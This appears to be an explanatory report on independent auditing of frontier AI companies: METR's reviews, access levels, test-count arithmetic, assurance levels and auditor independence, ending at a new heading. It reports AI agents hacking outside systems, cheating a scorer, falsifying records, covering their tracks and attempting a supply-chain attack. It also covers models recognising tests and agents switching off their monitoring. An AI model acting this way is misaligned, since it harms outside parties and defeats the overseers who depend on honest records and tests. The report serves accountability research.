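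METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust against a company's efforts to find it and shut it down, but METR expected this to become substantially easier within months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments, made up results or tried to cover their tracks.

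These findings describe the industry better than any one company. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so readers cannot easily tell whose agents were the hardest to control. Companies could remove or anonymise details about themselves, and METR noted this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so the public cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left.

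METR admits that its need for good working relationships influenced some of these choices. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions but wants clearer disclosure standards for future reviews.

### Investigations after something went wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and the company let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry continued. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to answer questions and fill gaps in the data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged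 and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI paid no fee but provided free access to its models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the investigators found that about 1,200 had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, as part of a wider effort to cheat it, whereas OpenAI had said, according to The Decoder, that they broke in to steal solutions to the test.

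Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated. Auditors often rely on such records, so they may need to check whether a model could have altered them. The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which left out earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's planned remedies. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version of the report had more than 100. METR edited the report's tone and emphasis after feedback from OpenAI. It knew that a report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and says this affected some of its judgement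 calls, though it stands by the substance. In October, METR also reported weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its agents.

Anthropic commissioned a similar inquiry in September. Its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a mistake gave them access to the open internet. Anthropic found those cases by searching 141,006 test sessions. But CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that the search missed a set of sessions, and that a fourth incident from January went undetected until August. Anthropic blamed two recurring problems. The models discounted evidence that they were on the live internet, and they were willing to take potentially harmful actions to complete a task.

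Anthropic engaged METR to investigate the incidents for eight weeks, which both sides could agree to extend. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the company promised access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who could share confidential information. These terms look broader than OpenAI's, but perhaps not as broad as METR would like. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

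If the eight weeks began with the announcement on 9 September, they ended in early November. METR published a major report on Anthropic that week, but The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* shows that this was a separate project. METR does not appear to have published any findings about the incidents by early December, so the public still has only Anthropic's explanation.

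### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its August risk report without an external review. Both thezvi and Constantin pointed out at the time that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one but had not. METR later reviewed two sections, with very different levels of access for each.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

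METR examined the section on automated research much more closely. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

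In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by a factor of less than two. The number matters because a doubling in the pace of progress can trigger Anthropic's threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup in progress from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

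Readers of the public statement could not tell how close Anthropic believed it was to the threshold, though the statement wasn't necessarily false and the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

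METR also examined the later acceleration and estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on an index combining many tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and one that included other developers' models gave 1.4. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an exact doubling.

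METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure. Employees' impressions do not establish how much AI contributed. The Indian Express reports that employees who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Faster work on individual tasks does not necessarily speed up a whole research programme by the same amount, and METR had warned in May that people are poor judges of AI's effect on their own work.

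The public cannot check most of these findings. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's reviewers found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

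Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of the findings and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But he argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would expose commercially sensitive information and could help other developers speed up too, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable concern, though a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead could give the same explanation.

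McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would report how it stood against its own policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had already concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test advanced AI models. In August 2024 the American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, measuring the models' skills in areas such as biology, cyber offence and software development.

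Tests like these can show what a model can do, but not whether the developer has described its own evidence fairly. They can still give other reviewers findings to follow up. The British institute had found in its tests that earlier Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research, and Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 refused much less. METR objected that the company had not explained the change, then dropped the objection when Anthropic privately explained the cause.

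### Invited guests

Outside review has made a difference. Anthropic corrected its account of how it trained Opus 4, and the public learned that the company's August estimate was closer to a doubling than the published wording implied. But METR could do this work only because companies invited it, so a developer that never invites reviewers avoids this kind of criticism. Most of the detailed reviews concern Anthropic, OpenAI has let reviewers in mainly after an incident, and Google and Meta appear only in the joint pilot.

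Depending on one organisation for so much of the work is also risky. If METR has a blind spot, few others have seen enough of the evidence to notice. METR's access to models from several competing companies also makes it an attractive target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) described how an intruder had compromised a researcher's personal computing instance and stolen a key to a partner company's models. Staff noticed a large increase in use that no evaluation could explain, and cut off the researcher's access. A security consultant confirmed that the intruder had taken nothing beyond that one key.

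## How much access does an auditor need?

METR's reviewers have interviewed staff and read internal records, but most outsiders who test AI models have only black-box access, which means they can send questions and read the answers. White-box access also lets auditors examine the model's internal workings, while grey-box access lets them examine a limited part of those workings. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) began much of the current debate with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They observed that asking a model questions can prove that a failure exists, but finding no failure reveals little about how the model would answer questions nobody asked. They favoured white-box access along with access to the developer's code, training data, documents and internal test results, which they called outside-the-box access.

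*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit because it is easy to repeat, works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also says the results match how a system would behave in practice, but that is true only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025, although a few government institutes had begun to see models' written reasoning and some internal documents.

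### From public queries to staff interviews

Anyone with an account can check how an AI product responds to a request, but only after its release. If a developer claims that its chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, a tester can ask in fifty different ways and publish the replies. A refusal, however, does not reveal whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter caught the question. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that limits on how many questions a customer may send can leave too few results for sound statistics.

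An auditor who can query a new model before release can check the developer's claim that it has no dangerous abilities while the developer can still delay the release. Time is the main constraint. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run the tests they already have, but not design new ones or repeat those that fail. Developers can also refuse early access. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot compel disclosure, and that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company denies it early access.

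An auditor needs access to a model without safeguards to tell whether it is unable to do something or only refuses to. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse, and they can switch off the filters around it. An auditor can use this version to check worst-case claims, such as a claim that the model could not help a weapons programme even if someone removed its safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons, which a customer testing the protected product might never discover. Testing the unprotected version doesn't show how hard the safeguards are to defeat, so the auditor also needs to attack the protected version.

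An auditor who can read a model's written reasoning has a better chance of telling whether the model failed a task from lack of ability or on purpose. But the written reasoning may omit important information. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit research lab Transluce, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person they were talking to, but that this is no longer visible in newer models. When Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity, the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, although the effects were small on average.

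An auditor with access to a model's internal workings can test claims that the model's answers alone cannot settle. With grey-box access, the auditor may see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and can use it to estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for one to appear. With white-box access, the auditor can also trace the model's internal activity and retrain the model. Retraining can test whether a developer has removed a harmful ability or only hidden it, because a few new examples are sometimes enough to bring back a hidden ability.

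Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives conservatives and liberals the same answers. An auditor with black-box access can only compare sample answers. An auditor with white-box access can also try to build a classifier that identifies, from the model's internal activity, which politics the user mentioned. If no classifier can do this, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its answers. But methods for interpreting models are imperfect, and a model's internals don't show how the company uses it.

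Other claims concern what the developer did during training. An auditor needs training records to check whether the company filtered dangerous biology out of its data or penalised suspicious reasoning. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of the latter. Records of computing power can help show whether the company has trained a model it did not mention. The auditor must also confirm that the records are complete and that neither staff nor AI agents have altered them.

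Governance documents, such as release checklists, incident reports and meeting minutes, let an auditor check whether a company followed its own procedure and who approved the result. They don't show whether the people who signed the checklist had read the evidence.

Auditors can ask about this in staff interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Employees can explain which documents matter and how decisions are actually made. But they may not know about problems in other teams, or may be afraid to describe problems in their own.

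One way to combine these kinds of access is to place assessors inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that they could examine models meant only for internal use, which outsiders may miss if they review models only when a public release is planned. The paper warns that some of this work would require expertise comparable to a senior alignment researcher's.

### How many tests are enough?

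Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent tries to switch off the software monitoring it in fewer than one task in 10,000. An auditor could give the agent many tasks and count the attempts. If the true failure rate is *p* and each run is independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

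When *p* is 1 in 10,000, *n* is 29,956, or about 30,000 runs. For rare failures, *n* is approximately 3 divided by *p*. An auditor who stopped after 1,000 runs would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure this rare, and would probably report a clean result.

If 30,000 runs produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, but not that it is zero. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and customers give the agent ten million tasks a day. The agent would try to switch off its monitoring about 100 times a day, yet there is only a 26% chance that 30,000 test runs would include at least one attempt.

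These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and do not merely repeat one another. If the agent misbehaves only when a password is about to expire, an auditor could run 300 unrelated tasks 100 times each and never see a failure.

### When a model recognises a test

The arithmetic understates the number of runs needed if the agent recognises some of the tests and behaves better in them. Let *r* be the share of test runs that it recognises, and suppose it never misbehaves in those. The failure rate during testing is then *p*(1 − *r*). If the agent recognises nine tests out of ten, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 looks like 1 in 100,000, and the auditor needs about 300,000 runs instead of 30,000. If it recognises every test, no number of runs is enough. The auditor usually does not know *r*, so they cannot correct for it.

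Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

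Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell whether they are being tested when someone asks them directly. Their results do not show how often models consider this unprompted, or whether they then act differently. Better tests can also be harder for models to recognize. UK AISI's *Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes simulated coding sessions that models distinguished from the institute's real use of Claude Code with accuracy close to chance, although the institute tested only a limited set of scenarios.

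Studies disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Similarly, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers changed how a model responded to harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being in a test.

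An auditor with white-box access can suppress a model's internal signs that it recognizes a test, then check whether it behaves worse. This is a strong practical argument for granting such access. In 2025, Hua and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. By adjusting its internal activity, they made it act during a test as it did with real users. An auditor with only black-box access could only have tried to make the test more convincing.

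Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to issue a judgement on whether Claude Opus 4.6 was aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued the goals its developer intended. Apollo declined because the model seemed to recognise the tests too often. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post, complains that Anthropic treated this as a procedural footnote. Apollo's decision left one of the outside checks on the model without an answer, though it is not evidence that the model was dangerous.

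A model may also behave badly because its reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against real people outside the test. After investigating, UK AISI (2026) advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because some models' reasoning also does so in real use.

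### The Volkswagen problem

A company can also make its product behave better in a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the deception, which laboratory tests had not detected for years, by driving the cars on roads with portable measuring equipment.

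In an episode of *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), Miles Brundage discussed the "Volkswagen problem" of designing AI evaluations that developers can't cheat. A developer could cheat without changing its model. It could recognise the auditor's account and send those questions to a more cautious version, or tighten its filters for the fortnight of the audit. It could also train the model on the auditor's questions. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

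An audit is supposed to convince people who do not already trust the company, and it cannot do so if a dishonest company could pass as easily as an honest one. Even if most developers would never cheat, Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments where the developer cannot watch or influence the tests, and a commitment from developers not to keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. They also want auditors to develop statistical signatures that confirm whether the model being tested is the one customers use.

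Examining real conversations is the closest equivalent to a road test. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need a way to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that random samples of past use do not help people anticipate new problems. An auditor probably needs both real conversations, to see how the model is behaving now, and artificial tests, to explore situations that have not yet arisen, along with privacy protections for the users whose conversations it reads.

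A result obtained honestly can also become misleading if the developer later changes the system. The 30,000 runs test one version of the coding agent with one set of tools and filters. If the developer gives the agent access to email the next day, the result may no longer apply, even though the underlying model is the same. Repeating the test after every weekly update would take more than 1.5 million runs a year.

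Brundage and colleagues want each finding to specify the model version and settings it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower rating after a material change. They admit that there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new audit. New evidence can also make a finding outdated. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment as low instead of very low when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, not to an update.

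### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level, and at the top level tries to rule out deliberate deception.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, visible reasoning, filters on or off, some internal documents | Most of what the company says | Possible already, with early pilots complete |
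| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, computing and governance records, interviews across teams | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
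| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, several independent teams, surprise inspections | That no unknown evasion method or flaw in well-studied cryptography exists | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor could test the claim that the coding agent tries to switch off its monitoring in fewer than one task in 10,000. It could run the 30,000 tasks, read the agent's reasoning and report that it found no attempts. But it would largely have to accept the developer's word that customers use the same version and that the developer's own tests had not produced worse results.

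At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests and check that the audited agent matches the one in use. It would also look inside the model for signs of deliberate underperformance, read reports of past incidents and ask engineers whether the agent had ever interfered with its monitoring. This would probably expose carelessness or selective reporting, but it might miss a worse-behaved agent that the company kept on a system outside the sample.

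An AAL-3 auditor would watch the agent in real use, including inside the company, and would know of every major training run. But it would have to assume that the monitoring worked, which is a problem when the claim is about an agent that might switch the monitoring off. At AAL-4, the auditor would have records that neither the company nor the agent could alter without leaving traces, and could inspect the machines without notice. Brundage and colleagues compare this level of confidence to what countries need when they verify arms control treaties.

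They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 resembled an AAL-2 audit in length and in the use of interviews, but covered a single question rather than the company's practices more broadly.

Cost is one reason not to require the highest level in every audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an audit at either of the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call the uncertainty in these figures very high. These sums are small for the largest developers but may not be for a new competitor.

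Charnock and colleagues have a separate three-step scale for the access itself, ranging from black-box queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. An audit can rank high on this scale and low on the other, because an auditor who sees everything but has only two days cannot justify much confidence.

### Trade secrets, theft and delay

Developers have reasons to resist deeper access. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they take seriously the risk that deeper access could lead to leaks.

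Even limited access can reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used the probabilities a model returned to work out details of the model's size and design. Auditors who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk, because rival companies regularly hire them. That comparison makes the risk from auditors look smaller, but it still adds to the risk from employees.

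Theft could harm the public as well as the company. Someone who copied a model could run it without any of the developer's safeguards, and an evaluator with a helpful-only version could misuse it directly. The theft of METR's key showed that evaluators can be the weak point, but developers are also vulnerable. Brundage and colleagues write that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Those thefts are a reason to audit security claims as well as to be careful.

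On-site review answers much of this objection, because auditors can examine a model without copying it. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Companies considering a merger already use "clean rooms", where selected people study confidential files under strict rules and stay out of decisions that would create a conflict of interest. An AI developer could lend auditors monitored laptops, record which files they open, and close their accounts automatically when the work ends.

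In a secure remote environment, the auditor sends a test to the developer's servers and receives only the result, so the auditor could run white-box methods without being able to download the model. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Secure hardware can hide the model from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

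A company can also use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about its private data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A developer might one day use this method to prove that it trained a model only on approved data, but such proofs still need far too much computing power to be practical for the largest models.

Under staged disclosure, a developer can begin with a summary and release more only when the auditor needs it to settle a claim, or it can divide sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees everything. The minimal version may reveal very little. OpenAI once simply confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the board and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is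 fair.

Disputes over redaction are harder to solve with technology. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to verify any agreed slowdown in AI development. Krywko reports that at Anthropic the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one. She and Chiodo also worry that auditors who share an office with employees will become reluctant to criticise them.

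Amodei's rule would be stronger if someone other than the company applied it. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes about redaction, so that a company could protect real secrets without being the only judge of what counts as one.

The most practical objection to longer audits is delay. They take up staff time and may hold up a release, and Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change so much in 20 business days that the auditor ends up testing something different from the final product. Standard terms and a dedicated contact at the company would shorten negotiations, and reviewing whatever changes slowly during the year would leave less to do before a release. Some delay would remain, but an auditor's warning is of little use to a developer that cannot postpone a release.

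### Testing without an invitation

Some useful testing happens without any agreement with the developer. An academic might notice that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in a particular language and try a few hundred variations to understand why. This person can look just like an attacker to the developer. The company's terms of service may forbid the tests, and Brundage and colleagues warn that researchers who fear a lawsuit or losing their accounts may avoid the work or keep the results to themselves.

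The safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues propose would protect such researchers from legal claims and account suspensions if they test in good faith under published rules, report flaws responsibly and do not take or misuse sensitive information. It needs both protections because being safe from legal claims matters little to a researcher who can no longer reach the model.

Software companies commonly publish policies that tell security researchers what they may test and where to report a flaw. AI developers could make similar promises by contract without waiting for legislation. Such a promise would bind only the company that makes it, so others might still be able to sue.

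The conditions also affect what researchers can find. If researchers had to register their accounts in advance, the developer would know which questions were tests and could treat those accounts differently, much as Volkswagen's software changed how cars ran during laboratory tests. Brundage and colleagues would let researchers wait until a dispute arose to show that they had met the conditions. This would keep the developer from identifying the tests in advance, but researchers would be less certain of their protection when they began.

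Invited auditors may need legal protection too. They usually have far less money than the companies they examine, and a developer whose share price fell after a critical report might sue. To avoid this, auditors could decline to examine the riskiest systems. But if the law shielded auditors too broadly, careless ones would have less to fear, and people harmed by a model might find that neither the developer nor the auditor was liable. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the protection to depend on whether the auditor followed established good practice, but standards of good practice for frontier AI still have to be written.

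A safe harbour would let an uninvited researcher test a public product without fear of reprisal, but it would not give access to anything the developer keeps private, such as a helpful-only model, a training log or the minutes of a release meeting.

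## Can an auditor chosen and paid by the developer be independent?

An auditor with full access may still be reluctant to report everything it finds. A developer usually chooses its own auditor, sometimes pays for the work, decides whether to invite the auditor back, and may later offer the auditor's staff better-paid jobs. Any of these can make an auditor lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

### Four threats to independence

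The most familiar threat to an auditor's independence is payment by the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessment organisations are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. They recommend that fees never depend on an audit's results, but consider this insufficient because the auditor may still hope for another contract. Developers can also pay in kind, as when OpenAI gave METR free model access for the Hugging Face investigation.

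Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't depend on a developer's fee, but their donors may have a financial interest in the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that includes METR, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard lets evaluators accept money from donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor who owns shares in a developer could lose money if an evaluator published a damaging report about it.

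The developer's power to choose or drop its auditor would remain a problem even if somebody else paid. Anthropic selects the reviewers of its risk reports, subject to its Trust's approval. When Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, he named METR as an example. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A company with several candidates can also pick the one it expects to be most lenient, and the candidates know this, which gives them an incentive to be lenient.

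An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs access to the developer's next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this need creates implicit pressure to avoid findings that might upset the developer. METR has acknowledged that such pressure affected some of its judgement calls.

A developer's goodwill also affects how freely its employees talk to evaluators. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators would learn less from interviewing them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

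The fourth threat is the movement of staff between developers and auditors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy. Hedley now leads Guidelight, one of the organisations whose industry ties Bak-Coleman criticises. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

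Future jobs can influence an auditor as much as past ones. Developers often lure away people with the right skills by making lucrative offers, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Bak-Coleman finds that AEF-1's employment check misses pending job offers, recent employment and past consulting. But someone who used to work for a developer may know where its problems are likely to be.

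Some critics worry more about shared beliefs. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI safety. An evaluator that shares its donors' fears about AI might exaggerate a risk, whereas a commercial conflict might lead it to play the risk down.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

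Few studies have tested what happens when the audited company loses control over its auditor. The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the plant and the regulator. The system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical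 textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
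- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors often made up their results. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors reported that 93% of plants met it. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

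Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

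About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and air pollution did not change significantly. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the effect look larger, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

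The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they could not tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but warned that the effects might fade over time, for example if the people checking the auditors began to collude with them.

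Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. Four years later it had not introduced on-site re-checking, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the experiment. The other two measures depend on re-checking, because without it an auditor can collect the fixed fee and still take money from the plant. Two other Indian states studied the scheme and did not adopt it.

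### What carries over to AI

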